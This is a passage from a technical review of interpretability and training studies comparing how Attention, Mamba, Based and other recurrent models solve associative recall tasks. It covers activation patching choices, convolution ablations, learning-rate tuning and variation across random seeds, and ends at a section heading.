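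Zhang and Nanda found a more serious discrepancy in GPT-2 small, on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". One attention head helps the model recognise that "John" occurs twice. Under noise, this head appeared to make the model worse at predicting "Mary" on two of their three scores, but under replacement it did so on none. They suspect that noise gives the layers inputs unlike any from training and so disrupts the mechanism being studied. They recommend replacement, though they call their evidence for this explanation tentative and do not dismiss the results from noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper peak.

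Any replacement has to preserve the number of tokens, because step 3 copies an activation to the same position in another string. This is easy in AR, where each key is one token, but in ordinary text it can limit what a researcher can test. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studied four kinds of corruption but could apply patching to only two, replaced words and misspellings, because the others inserted or removed tokens. Even among misspellings, it had to exclude examples in which the tokenizer split the misspelled word into a different number of tokens than the original.

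### Which activation to restore, and in which direction

Some restorations give a result near 1 in any model, so they don't distinguish Attention from Mamba. Restoring the key's vector at the input to the first layer undoes the corruption. Restoring the query token's vector at the output of the last layer recovers the prediction, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone.

Arora and colleagues intervened at the input and output of each layer, of its sequence mixer and of its MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. (Mamba has no MLP.) The full vector at the value token contains the token's identity, its position embedding and whatever the first layer has added, while the sequence mixer's output contains only what the mixer added. Recovery with the full vector therefore shows that the information is at that token, and recovery with the mixer's output also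 shows that the mixer put it there.

Even then, information may have its effect in a different place from where the model produces it. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that activation patching can pick out components that merely route or combine signals. In a deep model, a layer that passes on the link between C and 3 could have as high a recovered fraction as the layer that created it. A two-layer model has few candidates, which is one reason the AR results are so easy to interpret.

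Researchers can also restore several activations together. For the facts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time and found a more pronounced peak than when they summed the effects of restoring each layer alone. If several layers each contribute a little, restoring them together can push the answer over a threshold that no single layer reaches. A joint effect is therefore little evidence about any one layer in the group.

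The direction of the replacement also matters. Arora and colleagues put original activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer. A researcher can instead put corrupted activations into the original run and see whether the answer disappears, which tests whether the activation is necessary. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) supports both and uses the second by default.

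The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model sends the key's information along two routes, and either is enough to produce the answer. Restoring one route recovers the answer, but corrupting one route in the original run has no effect because the other still works. If the model needs both routes, restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, while corrupting one destroys it. Kadem and Zheng (2026) make the same point about redundancy in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, noting that removing either of two interchangeable heads has little effect, even when removing both has a large one.

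*PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, says that if the output does not change, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. This is right for a model with a single route, but it can mislead when a model needs two activations together, because each will appear irrelevant on its own. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) addresses this by testing removal and recovery on the same set of attention heads and changing the whole set at once, so its scores include interactions between the heads.

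On AR, restoring the vector at one token recovers the likelihood completely in each model, so that vector is sufficient. The vector at the other token is not sufficient, because restoring it does not recover the likelihood. To show that Attention's value-token vector is also necessary, one would run the original string and insert the vector from the corrupted run. The likelihood should fall from 100% to about 5%. The same change in Mamba should leave it near 90%.

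A restored activation may also fit badly with its surroundings, since it comes from a run on a different string. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, recommends patching unrelated activations as a control. If restoring the vector at F or 9 also brought back 3, the effect would not be specific to the link between C and 3. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) instead inserts a random vector of the same length as the real one. If the real vector works no better than the random one, the result shows only that the model is sensitive to disturbance.

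Testing every layer and token separately takes a lot of compute in large models. Attribution patching estimates the effects of many replacements at once from the slope of the output score, as if the network were linear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) examines the errors this causes, using the actual replacement as the reference. Arora and colleagues did not need the approximation for two-layer models.

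### Likelihood, accuracy or logits

Accuracy can miss a partial restoration. If an activation raises the probability of the correct answer, 3, from 5% to 45%, but 2 still has 50%, the model's answer remains wrong and accuracy does not change. A small further increase would make the answer right and move accuracy on that string from 0 to 1. Likelihood reflects both increases in proportion to their size. The two measures agree when restoration is nearly complete or absent, as it is for Attention and Mamba on AR.

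Zhang and Nanda found that probability can miss components that work against the right answer, because it cannot fall below zero. Attention's corrupted likelihood is 4.8%, so such a component can reduce it by at most 4.8 points, and the recovered fraction cannot fall below −0.05. The component would be hard to tell from one that does nothing. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which has no lower limit. It is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a particular wrong one.

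*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, also used logits rather than probabilities, because logits vary more smoothly and give a steadier recovered fraction. The choice can change the fraction considerably when recovery is partial. Suppose that only 3 and 2 are plausible answers, and that the probability of 3 is 99.9% originally, 4.8% after corruption and 50% after restoration. The recovered fraction is 0.48 with probabilities and 0.30 with the logit difference. Both are valid, but a reader comparing fractions from two studies has to know which score each used.

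The logit difference requires a specific wrong answer. Swapping A and C provides one, because the correct answer for the corrupted string is then 2. Replacing C with a new letter leaves the final C without a partner, so all the values in the string are equally good guesses and there is no specific wrong answer to use. Likelihood therefore suits the corruption Arora and colleagues chose, although it limits what they could learn about components that suppress the answer.

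Some studies do not divide the recovery by the size of the original drop. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports the raw increase in the probability of the right answer after inserting an activation averaged over several uncorrupted prompts. On AR, this kind of score would be 95.2 points for Attention at the value token and 85.4 for Mamba at the query. Both models recovered everything they had lost, so the difference reflects how well they perform the task rather than where they join the key to the value.

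The fraction becomes erratic when corruption barely lowers the score, so Arora and colleagues excluded whole training runs. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* excluded individual pairs of prompts, keeping 229 of 256 in one task. On ATR, such a filter would remove many of the strings a model can answer from the grammar alone. The remaining fractions would be steadier, but they would describe only the strings for which the model needs the key.

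## Identifying the component that does the work

Restoring activations between layers shows that Mamba's first layer usually delivers the answer to the query token, but not how the layer finds it. Two parts of a Mamba layer, the short convolution and the state update, carry information from one token to another. Arora and colleagues tested the convolution by training new models with a shorter convolution or none, and later by restoring activations inside the layers of models that had kept it.

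### Training with a shorter convolution

For the first test, Arora and colleagues retrained Mamba on AR with 32 pairs. They shortened its convolution filter from the default of four tokens to three, two and one, and then removed it. Accuracy fell abruptly when the filter went from two tokens to one, and Mamba failed to learn the task without the convolution.

A filter one token wide can only rescale the current token's vector. It still adds parameters to the layer, so its failure suggests that Mamba needs information about the previous token and not just extra parameters. A filter two tokens wide is enough because keys and values are adjacent in associative recall.

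In the matching test, Based also did badly on AR when its first-layer filter, normally three tokens wide, covered fewer than two. With a one-token filter, the first layer moves no information between tokens, so the linear attention in the second layer has no link between C and 3 to find.

Arora and colleagues also replaced the short filter in Based with one that spans the whole string and takes its weights from a small learned function. Accuracy again fell considerably. The long filter also covers the previous token, so training probably failed to find weights that pick out that one token. A short filter does not guarantee high accuracy, since Hyena has a three-token filter and still answers less than a third of AR queries correctly.

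Two other studies found that Mamba depends on the convolution. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* reports that a simplified one-layer model recalls almost perfectly with a two-token convolution filter, but without it does about as well as guessing among the values in the string. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a preliminary study of very small models, Boesch and Wee (2026) found that adding the filter to a Mamba-2 layer raised accuracy by 0.44.

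In the models that Arora and colleagues retrained, widening the filter affected accuracy and also made retrieval in the first layer more common. Retraining a model without one part may therefore also change what the remaining parts learn to do.

### Interventions inside the layer

The retraining test does not show what the convolution does in a Mamba model that has one. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Arora and colleagues investigated this by intervening inside the layers. They followed the same procedure as before but restored an activation within a layer, which makes it possible to separate the convolution's role from that of the state update.

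Ten trained models performed well enough on AR for this test to be informative. In nine of them, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the next key in the list. The information reached the value token in only one model, where the second layer's convolution moved it.

In the string A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the next key after C is F. A filter of four tokens covers 2, C, 3 and F when it reaches F, so its output there can contain both C and 3. The filter has separate weights for each component of the vector, which means that some components can copy the token two places back while others copy the token one place back. The state update can then store 3 in such a way that C retrieves it, and the final C reads it from the state. (After the last pair the next token is the divider, since there are no more keys.)

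Both steps fit in one layer, and tests of one-layer models confirm that one layer is enough for Mamba but not for Attention. At width 256, Mamba's accuracy on AR was 96.25% with one layer and 91.25% with two.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* gives the mathematics for a simplified layer with a filter of two tokens and no gating or nonlinear functions. Let xₜ be a vector with a 1 in the place reserved for token t and 0 everywhere else. The filter puts the previous token and the current one side by side:

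ξₜ = (xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The layer stores this pair in its state under the previous token:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + ξₜxₜ₋₁ᵀ

When a query q arrives, the layer reads the state with q and passes on only the half of each pair that held the current token:

y = Σᵢ xᵢ(xᵢ₋₁·q)

The dot product is 1 where the previous token matches the query and 0 elsewhere, so for the query C the layer returns 3. This version needs vectors as long as the vocabulary. The paper shows that much shorter vectors also work with high probability if they are nearly orthogonal, because most of the errors from the other pairs then cancel.

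The researchers then checked whether trained models use this solution. They could not just look for the weights in the derivation, because many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, if one matrix rotates all the vectors and the next undoes the rotation, the weights change but the output does not. They therefore multiplied the matrices along each path through the layer, which cancels such rotations.

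One product determines which stored tokens match a query. In the trained model, it was close to zero except where it compared the query with the stored previous token. The other product determines what the layer returns, and it passed on only the stored current token. The two-step solution predicts both patterns. Since this evidence comes from the weights, it does not depend on the choice of corrupted input, but it applies directly only to the simplified layer. For a full Mamba layer, the paper shows that accuracy follows a similar scaling law, which is much weaker evidence about the steps inside it.

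The width of the filter can explain why the two studies found the link on different tokens. A filter of two tokens cannot reach from C to F, so the simplified model can combine the key and the value only at 3. A filter of four tokens allows either 3 or F. If this explanation is right, the convolution should move the key to the value token in the models that Arora and colleagues retrained with a filter of two tokens, which would be easy to test.

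A researcher could easily miss the first step in Mamba, because attention puts its link at the value token and that is the obvious place to look. Testing the convolution's output only there would have revealed the link in one model out of ten, and the researcher might have concluded that Mamba rarely makes one.

### The same mechanism at one level and a different one at another

The table compares how three architectures solve AR. The Mamba row describes the nine models with the link at the next key.

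| Architecture | What moves the key | Where it goes | What fetches the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | First-layer attention | Value token | Second-layer attention |
| Based | First-layer convolution | Value token | Second-layer linear attention |
| Mamba | First-layer convolution | Next key | First-layer state update |

Mamba looks unlike Attention at the level of layers, because its first layer already outputs the answer. But the components in both architectures first move information about the key to a later token and then use the query to fetch the value. Mamba's solution is therefore direct retrieval at the level of layers, because one layer writes the answer to the query token, and induction at the level of components, because that layer works in two steps.

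An experiment in the opposite direction supports this. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) trained a one-layer attention model on multi-query associative recall and got 2% accuracy. Adding a short convolution before the queries, keys and values raised accuracy to 99%. Attention needs two layers for this task only when nothing else links neighbouring tokens. The contrast between one-layer and two-layer solutions comes largely from the convolution, so it is weak evidence about how softmax attention differs from a fixed-size state.

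Okpekpe and Orvieto also added the convolution to only one of the queries, keys and values at a time. Adding it to the queries did not help, and accuracy stayed at 2%. Adding it to the keys gave 99%, as the two-step account predicts. The key at the token 3 then contains information about C, so the final C matches it and attention returns 3. Adding it to the values also gave 99%, which is harder to explain. If the filter only looks backwards, the value at the matching C contains information about C and the tokens before it, but not the 3 that follows. Either the model retrieved the 3 in some other way, or the filter also had access to the next token.

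Attention and Mamba look different again when described in even more detail. In the first step, Attention's weights depend on the tokens, while Mamba's filter weights are fixed. In the second, Attention searches separate keys, while Mamba reads a state that blends all the pairs.

A claim that two models share a mechanism is incomplete until it states the level of description. The useful level depends on what the comparison is for. An engineer who wants to replace one model's first layer with another's needs to know what each layer passes on, which differs between Attention and Mamba. To predict how Mamba behaves when irrelevant tokens separate a key from its value, one needs to know that it links them with a four-token filter. Predicting how many key-value pairs a model can hold requires the most detailed description of the three, because the number depends on how the model stores them.

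### How the conclusion changed between versions

Arora and colleagues changed their description of Mamba after the finer test. In the June 2025 version of their paper, they wrote that SSMs other than Based link keys to values only at the last token, and that Attention and Mamba have "entirely different solutions". In January 2026 they concluded that Mamba does perform induction, through its short convolutions.

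The June version already contained the retraining results, which hinted that Mamba links each key to its value before the query arrives. Otherwise, it would be surprising if Mamba could not learn AR without a filter that mixes neighbouring tokens. But Arora and colleagues had not yet intervened on the parts of a layer because, as they explained in the paper's limitations, Mamba runs on optimised code that their software could not access between steps.

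The measurements between layers remain valid, but it was a mistake to infer from the lack of a link between layers that there was no link at all. The same mistake is easy to make with DeltaNet and Hyena, which also appear to retrieve directly. Hyena has a short convolution, so it might make a link inside a layer and still retrieve poorly. A test between layers cannot rule this out.

### Associative Treecall without convolutions

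The June version also overgeneralized from its retraining results. It says that Mamba and Based rely on short convolutions for both AR and ATR, but the retraining experiments it reports are all on AR. The January version adds retraining on ATR, and the results did not support that claim for Mamba. Without any convolution, Mamba still reached 93.4% on ATR at width 256, slightly more than Based and BaseConv reached with theirs.

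The score alone is weak evidence that Mamba retrieves the answer from the string, because BaseConv scored almost as high but could answer hardly any queries about pairs missing from its training data. The interventions are more informative because they showed that Mamba without convolutions had switched to two-layer induction. One layer moves information about the child to its parent, and the next layer uses the query to fetch the parent. Attention divides the work in the same way, but here the state updates do both steps.

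In ATR, Mamba can benefit from using its state to link tokens. In the string c d e f r q from the small grammar, the parent of c is q, five places later. A four-token filter reaches back only three places, so a single convolution can't link c and q. In AR, the key is always next to the value, so the convolution is enough.

Another result in the June version fits this explanation. When Arora and colleagues allowed grammar rules of up to ten symbols, which puts some children further from their parents, Mamba with its normal convolution scored 92.19% at width 256 and Attention scored 80.94%. Memorised pairs probably account for part of both scores. Still, if Mamba could link only tokens within reach of its filter, longer rules should put it at a disadvantage.

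Mamba therefore has at least two ways to solve recall tasks. It can link the key to the value with its convolution and fetch the answer in the same layer, or it can use the state updates of two layers. The architecture determines which solutions are possible, and the task and training determine which one a model learns. A phrase such as "Mamba's mechanism" is therefore too broad without the task and configuration. The nine models that put the link at the next key show how Mamba with a four-token filter usually solves AR with 32 pairs, but they provide little evidence about Mamba on a task with more distant pairs.

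The ATR result also makes the failure on AR harder to interpret. A two-layer Mamba without convolutions has two state updates on both tasks, so unlike Based with a one-token filter, it has the parts needed on AR for the solution it found on ATR. The larger vocabulary or shorter training on AR might have prevented Mamba from finding that solution.

### Removing a part before training and disabling it afterwards

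Removing the convolution before training tests whether a model can learn the task without it, while disabling it in a trained model tests whether that model uses it. The results can differ because a model trained with the convolution may depend on it after later parts of the network have adapted to its output. Mamba, for example, can learn ATR without the convolution, but disabling the convolution in a Mamba model trained with one could still ruin its accuracy.

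A convolution might help a model find a solution early in training but contribute little to the finished model. In that case, retraining without it would fail, while disabling it after training would have almost no effect.

Disabling a part can also remove more than intended. In Mamba, everything that enters the state passes through the convolution first. Setting the convolution's output to zero would remove the current token as well as the earlier ones, so any Mamba model would fail, whether or not it used the convolution to link keys to values. A better test would keep the filter's weight on the current token and set only the weights on earlier tokens to zero. An interchange intervention is even more specific because it changes only the information that depends on the key.

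This distinction helps interpret two conflicting retraining results. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained one-layer Mamba models on multi-query AR and reached 99% with the convolution and 98% without it, but Arora and colleagues found that Mamba without the convolution fails on AR. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained longer, with 50 passes through the data instead of 16, and searched more finely for a learning rate. They concluded that the state update, not the convolution, is the source of Mamba's ability to recall.

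Their result is good evidence that Mamba can learn the task without a convolution, but not that a Mamba model with a convolution leaves it unused. In nine of the ten models whose internals Arora and colleagues examined, the convolution carried the information about the key. Both findings can be true if Mamba uses the convolution when it has one and learns the task another way when it does not.

Such a route exists in principle even in a single layer. Mamba multiplies its old state by a factor that depends on the current token. When 3 follows C, the layer scales what it has stored about C by a factor that depends on 3, so the state keeps a trace of which value came next. Later tokens scale this trace again, which would make it hard to read after many pairs. Okpekpe and Orvieto compared accuracies and training curves, neither of which shows whether their models used the trace. Interventions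 on the models without a convolution could test this by restoring what the layer had stored about C just after it read the 3.

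## Separating limits of the architecture from failures of training

Interventions can locate a mechanism only in a model that has one. Arora and colleagues found that Mamba cannot learn associative recall without its convolution. This could mean either that no setting of the weights solves the task or that training did not find one that does. Okpekpe and Orvieto got 98% from a one-layer Mamba without a convolution, which suggests that the failure was in training.

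A single successful run proves that an architecture can solve the task at that size. Ruling a solution out takes a mathematical argument, because however many runs fail, another seed or learning rate might succeed. But such arguments don't show whether training will find a solution that exists. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes its analysis as covering what each class of model can realise, not what gradient descent finds.

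### The same architecture with different starting weights

In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) changed only Mamba's initial weights. In a small Mamba that had failed to learn copying, the layers mostly used recent tokens. Trockman and colleagues therefore gave the factor that scales the old state an initial value close to 1, so that the state keeps what it has stored. They also made the weights for writing to the state similar to those for reading from it, so that a token reads most strongly from what similar tokens wrote. The layer then starts out close to linear attention.

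With this initialization, a four-layer Mamba learned within a few hundred steps to copy, with reasonable accuracy, strings twice as long as those it was trained on. Earlier work had reported tens of thousands of steps. The architecture and state size were unchanged, so too little memory cannot explain the earlier difficulty at these lengths.

Something similar happens in state tracking, where a model has to keep a running result, such as the order of three objects after a series of swaps. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) studied a two-layer SSM that can solve this problem in theory. Standard training did not find a solution, but it helped to start training near one the researchers had derived by hand.

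Recurrent layers are hard to train partly because they apply the same update at every token. In the simplest case, the state is a single number, with hₜ₊₁ = λhₜ + xₜ. If every input is 1, the state settles at 1/(1 − λ), and its sensitivity to λ settles at 1/(1 − λ)². Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the state 10 times as large but the sensitivity 100 times as large, so a change in λ that was harmless before can now disrupt the output. *Recurrent neural networks* (Zucchet and Orvieto, 2024) showed that gradients can explode in this way even when the network remains stable.

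A small λ causes the opposite problem. At λ = 0.5, a token 20 steps back keeps about a millionth of its weight, so training gets almost no signal that remembering it would help. A recall task requires long memory, so it is plausible that only a few learning rates work, although Okpekpe and Orvieto say a formal explanation is still missing.

### Learning rates and the grids that miss them

Okpekpe and Orvieto did more than 3,000 training runs on multi-query recall and copying. For recall, they used strings of 64 to 512 tokens with 4 to 64 pairs, widths from 64 to 2,048 and three seeds. Two-layer attention models did well over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena had near-zero accuracy at most rates and came close to their best accuracy only in a narrow range.

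An earlier recall study, *Zoology* (2023, led by a different Arora), used a coarser grid of learning rates that could miss this window. Okpekpe and Orvieto reran its code with the original grid and a finer one. The finer grid generally improved the recurrent models, Mamba most of all. Mamba now solved the task even when the string was much longer than the model was wide.

The same problem may affect the scores in the main comparison. If Arora and colleagues spaced their six or so learning rates evenly on a logarithmic scale, neighbouring rates would differ by a factor of about four, and a narrower range of workable rates could fall between two of them. Part of Mamba's ten-point deficit on AR may therefore be due to tuning. That would not undermine the interventions, which they carried out on models that had learned the task.

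Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that Transformers and SSMs differ mainly in how well they train, not in what they can express. Their evidence supports this strongly for Mamba on these two tasks, but less strongly in general. Hyena still trailed attention at small widths after tuning. One-layer attention failed at every width up to 2,048, which they attribute to a lack of expressivity. Its loss dropped suddenly during training, as the loss of two-layer models does when they learn induction, but its accuracy hardly changed. A sudden drop in loss is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned induction.

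In their one-layer tests, DeltaNet was about as robust as attention to the choice of learning rate. They suspect Mamba is less robust because it multiplies its state by a decay factor at every step, which weakens the training signal from early tokens. DeltaNet's update does not require this decay. If DeltaNet is this tolerant, its drop to 55.5% at width 128 in the study by Arora and colleagues may have come from an unlucky seed rather than a badly chosen learning rate.

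In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, neither lowering Gated DeltaNet's peak learning rate to 0.0003 nor raising it to 0.003 improved its long-range recall. When the study's softmax Transformers started training directly on strings of four pairs, none of three seeds learned the task within 100,000 steps. In *Linear Attention Architectures*, Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) compared two optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's weights, on language models of 350 million parameters. Muon consistently gave a lower final loss than AdamW. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the training of both attention and recurrent models.

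### Changing one part while the memory stays the same size

Tuning makes a comparison fairer but does not show which part of a recurrent layer matters. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 differ in their update rules, and researchers often test Gated DeltaNet without a convolution and Mamba-2 with one. Boesch and Wee therefore switched individual parts on and off within each design. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and most of its recall results come from one-layer models with about 29,000 parameters.

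Every design first got the same amount of memory, so that none could win just because it had more. At width 32, a delta-rule layer stores a 32 × 32 matrix, or 1,024 numbers, so Mamba-2 was given 64 channels of 16 numbers each to match. The memory also has to be small enough to limit performance, since at width 128 every design solved every version of the task.

The convolution covers four tokens and adds about 500 parameters. Boesch and Wee count it as adding no state, although a layer that generates text token by token also has to keep the filter's last three inputs, up to 288 numbers here. These inputs can't hold pairs from earlier in the string, so they can't replace the state.

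The main task was multi-query recall with 32 pairs. The table gives average accuracy, first at a learning rate shared by all designs and then at the best rate tried for each. The diagonal layer is Boesch and Wee's own version of Mamba-2. It scales the entries of its state and adds to them, but, unlike the delta rule, it cannot correct the value stored under a single key.

| Layer | Convolution | Shared rate | Best rate tried |
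|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule (Gated DeltaNet) | No | 0.518 | 0.870 |
| Delta rule (Gated DeltaNet) | Yes | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Diagonal (Mamba-2) | No | 0.151 | 0.172 |
| Diagonal (Mamba-2) | Yes | 0.592 | not given |

At the shared learning rate, the convolution adds about 0.45 to both layers. Tuning the rate reduces the gain to 0.13 for the delta-rule layer, so most of the original gap came from a rate that did not suit the version without a convolution. The real gain may be smaller than 0.13, because the version without a convolution did best at 0.003, the highest rate Boesch and Wee tried for it.

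Tuning the learning rate hardly improved the diagonal layer without a convolution. Its best score is still 0.42 below that of the version with a convolution, which Boesch and Wee left at the shared rate. This seems to conflict with Okpekpe and Orvieto's 98%, but their Mamba models could be much wider and they searched a finer grid of learning rates. Boesch and Wee tried three rates over a factor of ten, with five seeds each. The remaining gap is good evidence that a small diagonal layer without a convolution is hard to train for this task, but it does not prove that the layer cannot solve it.

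The absolute scores for Mamba-2 are less reliable than the differences. Mamba-2 with matched state averages 0.592 in one of Boesch and Wee's tables and 0.849 in another, both over ten seeds. The official implementation scored 0.867 at the shared learning rate and 0.955 at its best learning rate. In the same session, the delta-rule layer with a convolution scored 0.967 and 1.000, so tuning reduced its lead over Mamba-2 from 0.100 to 0.045.

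Boesch and Wee tested the update rule separately in RWKV-7, a recurrent design with a correction term similar to the delta rule. Switching the term on raised accuracy from 0.390 to 0.653 without a convolution, but only from 0.958 to 0.992 with one. With a convolution and tuned rates, accuracy was close to perfect whether the term was on or off. Comparing designs without convolutions would therefore greatly exaggerate how much the update rule matters in practice, since most designs include a convolution.

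Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. He compared improved versions of gated linear attention, which simply adds to its memory, and Gated DeltaNet, with equal memory and tuned learning rates. Gated DeltaNet led on standard benchmarks at every size, but the lead nearly vanished when he added extra short convolutions to both. Both models already had one short convolution per layer, so his result concerns the effect of adding more local mixing to models that already have some.

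### Chance levels and the rebinding control

An accuracy of 0.151 looks poor but well above chance. Whether it is depends on how well a model can guess. Boesch and Wee draw the 32 values in each string at random from 26 possible tokens, so a model that ignores the string scores 1/26, or 0.038. A model that returns a random value from the string does better. It picks the right pair once in 32 attempts, and a wrong pair has the right value once in 26:

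1/32 + (31/32)(1/26) ≈ 0.068

Boesch and Wee treat this as the best score a model can get without linking keys to values. But with 32 draws from 26 tokens, the most common value appears nearly four times on average, so a model that always returned it would score about 0.12. The diagonal layer without a convolution scores barely above that, so it may have learned almost no links.

Calculating a floor requires the researcher to think of every way to guess. The rebinding control avoids this. After training, Boesch and Wee reassign the values in each test string so that no key keeps its own, and then count how often the model still gives the old answer. For example,

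A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

might become

A 3 C 9 F 1 D 2 C.

A model that retrieves the value of C now returns 9 instead of the old answer, 3. The set of values has not changed, so a model that guesses from it returns the same answer as before and keeps the same score on the old answers.

The delta-rule layer with a convolution scored 0.983 on the ordinary strings and 0.037 on the old answers after rebinding, which is about the chance rate of 1/26. Its accuracy therefore came from reading the pairs. One-layer attention models scored between about 0.11 and 0.17 on ordinary strings and just as high on the old answers after rebinding, so they had learned to guess better than chance without learning to retrieve.

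The control uses only the model's outputs, so it can show whether the model joins a key to its value, but not where. It takes much less work than an intervention.

### Four pairs among distractors

Boesch and Wee then reduced the number of pairs to four and put distractor tokens between the pairs and the query. They used two-layer models because one-layer models of every design failed. The recurrent models, which used delta-rule, Mamba-2 or RWKV-7 layers, all scored around chance (1/54, or 0.019), with a range of 0.014 to 0.023 across strings of 64, 128 and 256 tokens and five seeds in each case. The attention models scored 1.000 in all 15 runs.

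Boesch and Wee argue that the models had enough memory, because the same layers can store 32 pairs with at least 0.99 accuracy. Their results fully support this only for the delta-rule layer with a convolution, since their Mamba-2 and the RWKV-7 layer without a convolution scored about 0.64 on 32 pairs in the same test. The argument is strong for the delta-rule layer because the distractors in a 64-token string leave room for fewer than 28 further pairs, so even a layer that stored everything would have to hold fewer than 32.

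A memory that fades with time would not explain the result either, because accuracy should then have been higher for shorter strings. Boesch and Wee suggest that the models never learned which tokens to store. Each training string has only one answer, at the end, so training gives the layer little information about which earlier tokens to write to its state.

To test this, they kept the architecture and the length of training the same but drew the distance between the pairs and the query at random for each training batch, from zero up to the maximum. They always tested the model at the maximum distance. Training this way lets a model learn the easy, short-distance cases first and then extend the solution to longer distances. One seed's score rose from 0.021 to 1.000.

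They repeated the experiment with ten seeds and counted a run as locked in if its accuracy exceeded 0.8. With varied distances, 7 of 10 seeds locked in, against 1 of 10 at a fixed distance (p = 0.02). However, the models trained at a fixed distance also had to answer four queries per string instead of one. With four queries in both groups, 6 of 10 seeds locked in with varied distances, against 1 of 10 at a fixed distance (p = 0.06).

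Boesch and Wee's first distractor experiment allows a cleaner comparison, because the same layer had one query per string and a fixed distance, and none of its five seeds succeeded. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.03 for 7 of 10 against 0 of 5. This is fairly good evidence that varied distances help, though it rests on few runs. Unlike ordinary language models, these models read each string in both directions. A forward-only version with four queries and varied distances succeeded on 5 of 10 seeds.

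At greater lengths, the schedule of distances mattered. With strings of 256 tokens, random distances failed in all nine runs, but gradually increasing the maximum distance worked in four of five. At 512 tokens, the gradual increase failed in all six runs. Boesch and Wee then increased the distance only while accuracy stayed above 0.6, and all six runs succeeded. Anyone who stopped after an earlier attempt could have reported a length limit that the architecture does not have.

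Attention also failed in some runs when the distances varied. A version with learned position embeddings failed in all five runs, while one with rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens, succeeded on 6 of 10 seeds.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, also traced a failure of recurrent models to gaps in their training. Performance can drop on texts longer than those used in training because the model's state takes on values that never occurred during training. Models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens could handle 128,000 after about 500 extra training steps that exposed them to a wider range of states. Those steps amounted to about 0.1% of the original training, so the architecture had not caused the length limit.

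### Why averages over seeds can mislead

In the distractor task with a fixed distance and four queries, nine seeds scored 0.02 and one scored 1.00. The average is about 0.12, which none of the ten models scored. Boesch and Wee call such training a lottery and report how many seeds succeed instead of the average score.

The choice of which runs to report also affects what readers learn from a study. In this case, a study with one seed would most likely have reported 0.02, and one that chose the best of ten would have reported 1.00. Arora and colleagues report the best of about six runs. At least one of six runs succeeds 47% of the time if each has a 10% chance of success, and almost always if each has a 70% chance. Two architectures can therefore have the same best score even though one is far harder to train.

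With few seeds, luck can look like an effect of the design. After three seeds, Boesch and Wee's delta-rule layer seemed to lose 0.32 in accuracy when they added decay. After 20 seeds the averages were 0.561 without decay and 0.518 with it, a difference well within chance (p = 0.86). The layer without decay had scores from 0.09 to 0.93, so three seeds were far too few. (The preprint's discussion still gives the older figure.)

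A lock-in rate depends on the threshold. In a harder distractor task where the distractors reuse the keys, a forward-reading model locked in on 1 of 10 seeds at a threshold of 0.8 but on 3 of 10 at 0.6. Listing every seed's score avoids this problem.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the runs fell into a successful group and a failing group. As the models grew, the share of successes rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. A researcher with one run per size would probably take that size as the minimum for the task, but some smaller models succeeded, so the true minimum was lower. One-layer models never succeeded at any width, so a limit of the architecture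 is more plausible in their case.

The two groups remained visible when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so they were not a side effect of counting answers as right or wrong. They also appeared in a pretrained model with 500 million parameters. The researchers reset its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times, each time training it further on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. With a suitable mixture, some versions learned to answer in the required format and others stayed near zero.

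Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, connect such differences between seeds to the formation of attention patterns. They studied Pythia Transformers trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes. All ten models learned to continue a repeated sequence at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. When a model did learn, the probability it assigned to the right answer rose abruptly as new attention patterns formed. One pattern attended to the previous token and another copied the answer, as in induction.

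Baherwani and colleagues then took the last saved version of a model before it succeeded and replaced the attention patterns in 16 of its heads with those from the next saved version. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier version was mainly missing the right attention patterns. This kind of intervention can show what a failed run lacks if there is a successful version of the same model to compare it with.

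Averaging across seeds can mislead just as much with mechanistic metrics. Suppose an architecture is trained with many seeds, and half the resulting models retrieve the answer in the first layer and half in the last. The average recovered fraction would be about 0.5 in each of those layers, which looks like one mechanism spread over two layers, although no model works that way. Researchers need to classify each run by its mechanism before averaging.

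### Controls to look for in a comparison

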